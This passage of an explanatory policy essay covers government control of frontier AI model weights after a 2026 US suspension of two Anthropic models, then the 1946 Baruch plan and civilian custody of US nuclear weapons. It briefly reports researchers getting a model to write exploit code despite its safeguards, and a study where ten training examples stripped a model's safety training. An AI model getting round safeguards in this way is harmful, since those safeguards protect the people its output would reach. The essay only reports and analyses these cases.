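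Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive required it to block all foreign nationals from using both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

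National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a frontier model. The reason, which emerged later, was that researchers at Amazon, one of the companies that rent computing capacity to Anthropic, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

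Anthropic replied that the discovery was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. The published evidence favors Anthropic, though the government never published its evidence.

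On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners" in the United States, Wingrove and Metz report. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Restoring the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted filters.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce secretary wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced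 AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

During those nineteen days the weights stayed where they were. Anthropic kept possession and title, and the government took over deciding who could have access. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch off every authorised copy, but it would not have disabled a stolen one.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls were the wrong tool because they normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, whereas this order shut a whole class of people out of a working service. The National Law Review also points out a practical difficulty: many companies had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee could use Fable 5 without logging in to it.

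Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems, and they also lost access. Hendrix notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had told American agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their forces depend on. A week later, Washington made a company cut off US allies in this way. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch", and they would probably be no more comfortable if the US government held the weights itself.

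### A review that companies may decline

The June case changed how companies treat the government's voluntary review of new models before release. The executive order of 2 June gave three agencies 60 days to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* lists the agencies as the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

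On 26 June, without waiting for the definition, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, despite the order's disclaimer. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the description fits, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product for nineteen days will take a government request seriously.

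The administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) lists what outsiders still could not find out by mid-October in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops a company from sharing a model with foreign governments. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the rules, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

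Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability would show developers what to train for and attackers what to look for. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold so that developers at least know whether the review applies to them, which would have little downside for the government.

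Secrecy about the decisions themselves is harder to defend. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats the same status. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangement the public might not find out if it did. The organisation accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law.

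A later set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the commitment but finds that it doesn't explain when the government may step in or with what tools.

### Vaults, escrow and split keys

The government's power in June depended on a company's cooperation. Three other designs would give another party partial or full custody of the weights, or of the means of reading them.

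In a government vault, the state would keep the master copy of the weights in a guarded building and destroy or recall other copies. Users would send in questions and receive answers. The vault would protect the weights from criminals and company staff and stop the company from running the model in secret, but it would not protect anyone from the government. Officials also could not be certain that no earlier copy survived, because outsiders cannot tell a deleted file from a hidden one.

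A vault also works best for a model that few people use. A model that served the public would need thousands of copies and enough chips to run them, so the vault would have to be a large data centre with a fast connection to the outside world. A government could more realistically use a vault for models that a developer has finished training but not yet released.

Escrow means leaving something with a neutral party that must hand it over when stated conditions are met. Software companies already do this with source code, so that a customer can maintain a program if the supplier goes bankrupt. An escrow agent could similarly hold a model's weights for a hospital system or an allied government, which would protect the customer if the developer collapsed or changed its mind.

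Escrow would not make theft less likely, because it adds another copy to steal. It might also fail in a case like June's. A European agency entitled to Mythos 5 under an escrow contract would still have needed an American licence to receive it, unless the copy was already in Europe and the escrow agent was willing to defy the US government.

The third design encrypts the weights and divides the key. Forethought's proposed consortium would require six of nine founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The method dates from 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number among five people so that any three can recover it but any two together learn nothing about it.

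It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is 7. The person dividing it picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five holders receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The secret is the value at x = 0. The first three holders can recover it:

f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

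Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders cannot, because a parabola through their two points can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two shares reveal nothing about that height.

When three of five shares are required, a thief has to steal from three holders, and two holders can lose their shares or refuse to cooperate without locking everyone out. But any three holders can conspire, or block all use by refusing to cooperate. Raising the threshold makes conspiracy harder, but it also lets fewer holders cause a deadlock.

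A split key protects a stored model well. Its larger weakness is that the chips need the weights decrypted to run the model. Once three holders have agreed, the complete key and the decrypted weights exist on some machine, and whoever controls it may be able to copy them. The weights stay decrypted for as long as the model is serving customers, so their security depends on sealed hardware, which someone with physical access can probably still break.

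| Arrangement | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Company custody with a government veto, as in June | Use of the model through the company's own service | Theft; a company that secretly disobeys; arbitrary decisions by the government |
| Government vault | Criminals, company insiders, secret use by the company | Misuse by the government; copies made earlier |
| Escrow | The developer's bankruptcy or refusal to supply | Theft; an agent that obeys another government |
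| Key split three of five | One or two dishonest, hacked or missing holders | Three who conspire; copying while the model runs |

Using the vault and the split key together would reduce some of the weaknesses of each. A government could guard the encrypted file while courts, allies and the developer held shares of the key, so that neither the guards nor the key-holders could use the model alone. All of them would still have to trust the people who trained the model, because those people had the weights before encryption.

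### Getting the abilities without the file

A perfect vault protects one file. Somebody who wants what the model can do may not need it.

Distillation trains a student model on another model's answers, so the copier doesn't need the weights. A billion tokens of answers would take up about 4.5 gigabytes as text, less than half of one percent of the size of the one-terabyte weights. At RAND's 2024 estimate, the computing needed to generate the answers would cost under $5,000, although a developer would charge its customers more. The student usually ends up weaker than its teacher, and whoever trains it needs chips and a decent model to start from. A limit on outgoing data that made stealing the weights take three months would still let those answers out in about ten hours.

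Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use as a defence against both theft and distillation. It would help with theft but can do little about distillation, because the copier learns from answers that the provider deliberately sends out. Providers can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, but a copier can spread the questions over many accounts.

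A rival that had the training methods and enough chips could train a similar model from scratch without stealing the weights, much as a laboratory could rebuild a virus from its published sequence. The weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but the methods are spread across code, documents and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways the methods can leak, and the experts they consulted rated human ones, such as a careless conversation, as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

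The simplest alternative is to download a model whose weights are public. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

If open models' lag in cybersecurity holds, one would match Mythos 5's hacking skill around the turn of the year. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so open models lag the weights a vault might contain by longer.

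Open models also lack the protections that the government and Anthropic spent June arguing about. Anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave out the classifiers and cheaply remove the model's safety training. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers adjust. The same kind of attack worked on Llama 2, an open model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American review framework expressly excludes open models once they are released. The framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the US government's good graces, which a source told Axios China doesn't care about.

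Gomes concludes that restricting access can backfire, because people who lose a monitored service will turn to smuggled chips and downloaded models that nobody monitors. People do get around restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, and by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. But this doesn't show that the world is less safe than it would be if the best models were free to download on the day they were finished.

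Custody of weights can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and in cybersecurity a delay of even a few months is useful. The companies that got Mythos in April could start repairing flaws about half a year before a comparable tool would be available to everyone, by Epoch's estimate. The same delay helps much less against a danger that nobody can repair in half a year, unless governments also persuade the developers of open models to stop releasing them.

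## The 1946 plan for one international owner of atomic materials

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body own or manage every activity that could help make them, starting with uranium. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and by 1959 the arms race had produced more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

The proposal grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which five consultants wrote for the State Department as a starting point for negotiation. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee appointed it. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed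 the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. Oppenheimer wrote much of the text because his colleagues knew little about atomic energy, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. Each country would run its own atomic industry and promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that it kept the promise. After studying the details, all five concluded that such a system could not provide security.

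The plan proposed a single international owner mainly because most of the steps toward nuclear power are also steps toward a bomb. A reactor that runs on uranium also makes plutonium, which can fuel another reactor or a weapon. An inspector who finds plutonium therefore has to work out what the owner intends to do with it before concluding that there is a violation.

Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and they would soon fall behind if they did no research.

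Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. Barnard and colleagues doubted that anyone good enough for this "dreary task" would want it. They expected Americans to dislike prying foreigners as much as anyone else would. Any bribe or threat, or even an accusation of one, could cause a quarrel between governments.

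Finally, inspection would not ease the rivalry that made it necessary. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

The consultants still wanted inspectors, but with far fewer things to inspect. They may have been too pessimistic about inspection, since governments later settled for weaker arrangements in which inspectors check nuclear fuel that countries own themselves. But several countries already had bombs by then, so the aim of those arrangements was more modest.

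### An owner from the mine onward

The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease uranium and thorium deposits wherever they were worth mining, and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the stockpiles, the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs, and it would do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do other atomic work under licence.

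The Authority would possess the dangerous materials, hold title to them and decide how they were used. It would lease fuel to power stations it did not own, so it would keep title to that fuel. The lease would also give its staff the right to enter the power station.

Exclusive ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, and inspectors no longer have to judge what the uranium is for. A hidden mine might escape notice, but the consultants thought a whole programme from mine to bomb was too big to conceal. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to let inspectors in. The consultants did not explain what would happen if the country refused.

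The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Reactors can turn thorium into bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process, so the consultants included thorium mainly in case some uranium escaped control. They expected these facts to hold for at least a decade or two. They also thought fusion would be impossible on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need an atomic bomb to set them off.

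The consultants also hoped that the Authority would be a good place to work. Its engineers would design reactors, look for new uses of radioactivity, and do much of the inspecting while visiting laboratories as advisers. This seems sensible, but it would have given the Authority mixed duties, because the body created to prevent atomic war would also have been the only one in the world allowed to develop better atomic explosives.

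### Dangerous and safe activities

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning either into a weapon. They also called an installation dangerous if its operator could adapt it to do one of these things with minor changes. They called an activity safe if, with a little supervision, its operator could not use it to help make a bomb.

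Radioactive tracers in medicine were clearly safe, as were small research reactors, which would hold and produce too little material to matter. Large power reactors, from 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, were a marginal case. The consultants would have allowed countries to run them if they burned "denatured" fuel and had no room for the extra uranium or thorium from which a reactor makes new bomb material. They estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one of these reactors would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

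Denaturing meant mixing the fuel with another isotope, a variant of the same element that chemists cannot separate out. The fuel would still run a reactor but supposedly not explode. The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946 and by 9 April had to respond to public doubts about denaturing. Its statement that day announced that Leslie Groves of the Manhattan Project had called leading scientists together to assess how much safety denaturing offered (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe describe denaturing as a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out.

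Without denaturing, the big power reactors would have been dangerous, and the Authority would have had to take over far more of the industry. Even if denaturing had worked, this international monopoly would have owned about half of the world's atomic electricity. Dangerous reactors, which also produce power, had to make the fuel for the safe ones, and the consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor.

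### What happens if a country seizes a plant

In 1946 the important American plants were at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and the bomb laboratory was at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret projects of their own. The Authority would build similar plants and stockpiles elsewhere until there was a rough balance.

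The United Nations might post guards at these plants, but Barnard and colleagues admitted that the guards could be little more than a token, since a host country could always overpower them. The protection would come from having similar plants in other countries. A seizure would be impossible to miss, and the country that moved first would gain little because other countries would have plants on their own territory.

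Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, wrote in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. He thought a country that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants across countries would therefore shorten each host's path to a bomb, but it would also let everyone know when a country had started toward one.

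Whether this is a good exchange depends on how fast other governments react. Suppose four countries have similar plants and one of them seizes its own. If the other three seize theirs in the same week, all four will have bombs at about the same time. If the three spend four months arguing about what the seizure means, they will be four months behind. Countries with no plant would have to rely on one of the three being friendly.

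### What Baruch changed

President Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and the plan he presented on 14 June differed from theirs in several ways.

The biggest change was punishment. The consultants had assumed that a seizure would alert other countries, which would then do what they thought necessary. Baruch wanted a treaty with penalties fixed in advance for five offences:

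- having or using an atomic bomb
- having or separating material fit for one
- seizing the Authority's property
- interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its permission

Zaidi and Dafoe write that the penalties could have included atomic attack.

Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic matters. His speech was well received, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

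Baruch was vaguer than the consultants about ownership. His Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and the arrangements for each type of mine would depend on local conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as a way to leave mining and refining to private companies. If so, it weakened the original plan's best feature, because a mine not run by the Authority would no longer be a violation in itself.

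### The American bombs come last

The consultants proposed that the Authority first survey and take control of raw materials, then take over the production plants, and deal with explosives last. They expected governments to negotiate the date on which the United States would hand over its bombs and bomb plants. But Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened, and that the American government would decide when to stop.

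The United States would also share its knowledge in stages. Other governments would first learn enough to judge whether the plan could work. Once the Authority was set up, it would get most of the remaining science, then engineering know-how when it was ready to run plants, and finally the design of the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb.

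Barnard and the other consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead. This assurance was probably necessary to win support in Washington, but the advantage it described was also a reason Moscow might object. The consultants thought the plan's schedule would affect whether countries accepted it but not whether it worked.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would only stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had once the control system was operating and the penalties were in place. Before then, the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets in the early stages and then walk away. They list the survey among Baruch's changes to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, but that report had already made control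 of raw materials the Authority's first job.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should be allowed to go on making bombs for most of the process.

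Washington had briefly considered a looser schedule in a State Department plan of December 1945, which would have allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But when Secretary of State James Byrnes took a proposal to Moscow that month without the key passages on stages, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a three-page text, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). It reversed the order of steps in the American plan. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. They would have six months from the start of the agreement to pass laws against violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time (National Library of New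 Zealand).

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them and does the mining | Under the Authority's "dominion", perhaps with private operators | Remain in national hands |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they make | Remain in national hands |
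| American bombs | To be negotiated | Go once controls are working | Go within three months |
| Punishment | Other countries respond as they see fit | Penalties fixed in advance | National laws, with Security Council action if necessary |
| Veto over punishment | No change | Abolished | Kept |

Critics objected that governments would be punishing their own violations. Gromyko answered in late July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions and that the Americans exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that the Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, cited earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

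Under the Soviet offer, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was building them at the time. Historians generally think it made the offer for propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept.

### The vote and the deadlock

The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. Historian David Holloway's Wilson Center essay, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, follows the change through Stalin's cables. In October Dmitry Skobeltsyn, one of the delegation's scientific advisers, warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies under the Security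 Council.

This was a real concession on inspection, but it left the atomic industry under national control and the inspectors under a council where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Acheson-Lilienthal group had rejected inspection of that kind in March.

Baruch did not change his position much either. The text he submitted on 5 December, which survives in Russian translation in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946), still required the permanent members to promise not to use the veto to protect a violator. At the end of the month the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was not final, because the proposals then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them. A US Energy Department history, OSTI's *International control*, calls the plan a dead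 letter by early 1947.

The talks continued anyway. In November 1948 Moscow told its delegates to reject quotas on atomic production unless a ban on the weapons came first. A majority of the Commission eventually supported an American proposal to suspend its work. According to United Nations records, a delegate from Soviet Ukraine told the Security Council that this was an attempt to wreck the resolutions of 1946. The two sides still had no agreement when the Commission's chairman wrote to the Security Council on 29 July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

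### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have saved it. Some causes look much more important than others.

The veto is probably the least important issue, although Baruch spent most of his effort on it. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, and a UN veto could not stop them. Baruch also made it hard for himself to compromise by telling the American public that the issue was essential.

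The United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other. They were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. The United States had sent most of its army home and was relying on the bomb to deter the Soviet troops in Europe. Skobeltsyn predicted that any international authority would in practice be American. But mistrust alone does not explain much, since governments that trusted each other would have had little need for the Authority.

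Secrecy made a deal seem less urgent to the Americans. Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed this partly because he was secretly buying up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97% of world output. Scientists who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner could not argue with him, because secrecy rules kept them quiet and they could not see his evidence. Even American war planners did not know how few bombs the country had. A plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

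Secrecy was also a problem that more courteous diplomacy could not have solved, since any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have shown them where to bomb. The order of steps made this worse, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its sites while the United States still had the only atomic bombs.

Holloway puts more weight on Stalin, who had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The cables show that Stalin followed the negotiations closely, but Holloway does not take this as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. On this reading, a better schedule or a more tactful negotiator would have made no difference. Zaidi and Dafoe also report that the historian Shane Maddock puts more of the blame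 on Washington and thinks Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda from the start.

Stalin's determination to build a bomb seems the strongest single explanation for the plan's failure. But Gromyko also gave a reason for that determination: Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. Nothing in the American schedule showed that Stalin was wrong. Nobody offered to remove the bombs early and still inspect everyone, so nobody can know how Stalin would have responded.

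### Lessons for later attempts

Zaidi and Dafoe also draw some more hopeful lessons. The plan was radical for its time, yet it became official policy within a year of Hiroshima, which suggests that a large enough shock can make governments consider ideas they would normally dismiss. Technical experts can have great influence at such moments, although Oppenheimer lost most of his after making a bad impression on Truman. Officials close to retirement may also be more willing to take risks. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal for international control just before he left office.

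Some of the plan's backers wanted to prevent an arms race, while others wanted to look reasonable and blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. Support with such mixed motives can disappear quickly, and by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegation to withdraw from the talks. Public support was not firm either. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

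The other possibility was force. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. Truman's government had good practical reasons not to try, since it had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where the Soviet plants were. MIRI's draft treaty would let members bomb a forbidden data centre, which depends on their having much better intelligence than the United States had then.

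### What carries over to chips

AI chip production depends on ASML and TSMC, a bottleneck at least as narrow as uranium's, so a custodian could start with the factories much as the Authority would have started with the mines. But a bottleneck can end sooner than expected. Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb because he thought its uranium ore was too poor to be useful, but it needed only four. Governments that count on China's chip industry staying behind could make the same mistake. The chip bottleneck also weakens in a way the uranium one did not, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability.

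The location of chips can also serve as a warning. Under MIRI's draft treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility has broken the rules, whatever the chips are being used for. But companies would still run the chips inside monitored facilities, and inspectors would have to work out whether a job was permitted. Lilienthal's group thought this kind of arrangement was hopeless for plutonium. Applied strictly, their argument would require the custodian to run the data centres itself.

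Denaturing was meant to allow harmless uses of reactor fuel while preventing dangerous ones. The treaty's slow cables would do roughly the same for data centres, but an operator could replace a cable far more easily than a chemist could purify denatured fuel.

Spreading data centres among countries would give much less warning than spreading atomic plants. Baruch thought a country that seized a plant would need about a year to make a bomb. The largest training runs of 2025 would take about five days on a site the size of Colossus 2, so even if the country that seized it needed time to prepare, other governments would have only weeks or perhaps months to agree on a response. If the site also held a finished model, the country could start using that model immediately.

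Balance would also require the United States to help its main rival, which is the opposite of its current policy. A custodian would have had to add about 4 million H100-equivalents to the 1 million that Chinese companies owned to put a quarter of the world's AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

The hardest part of applying the 1946 plan to AI is the order in which countries give up what they own. Suppose the five big American owners, with about 14 million H100-equivalents, and the Chinese companies, with 1 million, agreed to hand all their chips to a custodian in stages. If both sides handed over the same number at each stage, China would have none left when the Americans still had 13 million. If both handed over the same percentage, the Americans would keep their fourteen-to-one lead until the last stage. China would prefer the Americans to hand over 13 million first, so that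 the two sides were equal before it gave up anything, but Washington would probably reject that, as it rejected Gromyko's proposal.

MIRI's draft avoids some of this by putting the largest data centres on both sides under monitoring on the first day. But it also lets people keep running the models they already have, so the country with the best models would keep that advantage while its rival declared where all its chips were. Wallace raised a similar objection to the 1946 plan. The problem may be worse for AI, because a country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

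## Nuclear warheads kept apart from the forces that would fire them

While Baruch and Gromyko argued over who should own the world's uranium, Congress gave custody of the American bombs to civilians. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 assigned them to the new Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members and David Lilienthal as its first chairman. The commission would store the bombs, and the armed forces would fly them to their targets. Some twenty years later, the armed forces held every finished weapon. China has also kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and still does with nearly all of them, but the organization that stores them is part of its armed forces.

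Both countries needed a way to own nuclear weapons without letting the people trained to fire them do so on their own.

### A civilian keeper

The main record of the American case is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The Pentagon later released it with many numbers and place names removed. The historian Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that supporters of the Act feared generals in charge of the bomb would start a thoughtless arms race, bypass democracy and make life unpleasant for scientists.

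The Act made one large exception, which let the president direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces in whatever quantity he thought national defence required. Later transfers relied on this clause or on its near-identical successor in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so Congress never had to vote to end civilian custody.

At first there were few bombs to argue over. When officials briefed President Truman in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled and no team was qualified to assemble them. The written report left a blank for the number of weapons, and Lilienthal told the president in person that there were about 13. Wellerstein estimates that an atomic attack would have taken weeks to prepare.

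The military asked for the bombs anyway in November 1947. General Brereton, chairman of the committee linking the armed forces with the commission, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces could not be ready at all times without "actual custody of the completed weapons". A week later Admiral Solberg, another member of the committee, raised the matter with Lilienthal. The military argued that it did not have instant access to the bombs and, with no experience of storing or maintaining them, could not have relied on them even with such access. Lilienthal, not much impressed, replied that only the president could change who had custody, and complained that nobody had told the commission about a coming training exercise with nuclear weapons.

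### The argument of 1948

The two sides met in New Mexico in the last week of May 1948, at the Los Alamos laboratory and the nearby Sandia base. The liaison committee, under a new civilian chairman, Donald Carpenter, gave the commission a definition of custody. A custodian would have to:

- keep account of the weapons and their parts
- protect them in storage
- inspect them
- repair them when it had the skill to do so
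- make them available for training combat crews
- make them available to scientists who wanted to study and improve them

The definition does not cover the decision to use a bomb. Both sides accepted that the president would make that decision, so they were arguing about custody in the narrow sense. But because the custodian had to provide weapons for training, even a civilian one would regularly have to let soldiers handle them.

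Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued for leaving the bombs with the commission. They were complicated and needed constant testing, and skilled people testing them would also notice ways to improve the design. He did not think soldiers could learn to do that. He thought a good plan for handing the bombs over in an emergency would meet the military's needs.

General Kenneth Nichols replied the next day. He had just taken over the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which handled nuclear matters for all the services. He said that the weapons must be under a single military command, and that men who might have to use a bomb in battle needed to handle, assemble and repair it beforehand. He later made the same case in a memorandum, warning that when "two masters" control one function, simple confusion may leave something essential undone.

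Carpenter thought they could compromise by having the military do everything except the scientific work of improving the weapons, for which the commission's staff would have access. Lilienthal refused. A week later he conceded only that the commission could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases, but this turned out to be a large concession.

By then the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany but left the bombs in the United States. On 21 July the defense secretary, James Forrestal, formally asked him to transfer the stockpile. Truman turned him down and announced three days later that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities". He told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

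Bradbury's argument was the weaker of the two in the long run, because training could answer it. Wellerstein suspects that there were always reasons beyond the technical ones. Lilienthal's journals show two concerns that more training would not have resolved. He thought the military was far too eager to use the bomb, and he wanted to defend his new agency's territory.

Truman's decision also gave the commission a job it lacked the staff to do. At Site Baker, one of the permanent stores, it had 11 people, while the military had about 500, including two assembly teams of 77 men each and some 200 guards. Soldiers inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs there under the commission's supervision. By 1950, civilian custody therefore meant that a few civilians controlled access to weapons that soldiers looked after.

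### One exception after another

A bomb of this period had two parts, a capsule that held the plutonium or uranium and a "non-nuclear assembly" that held everything else, including the conventional explosives. A crew could insert the capsule shortly before use, so the government could give the military the assemblies while the commission kept the capsules.

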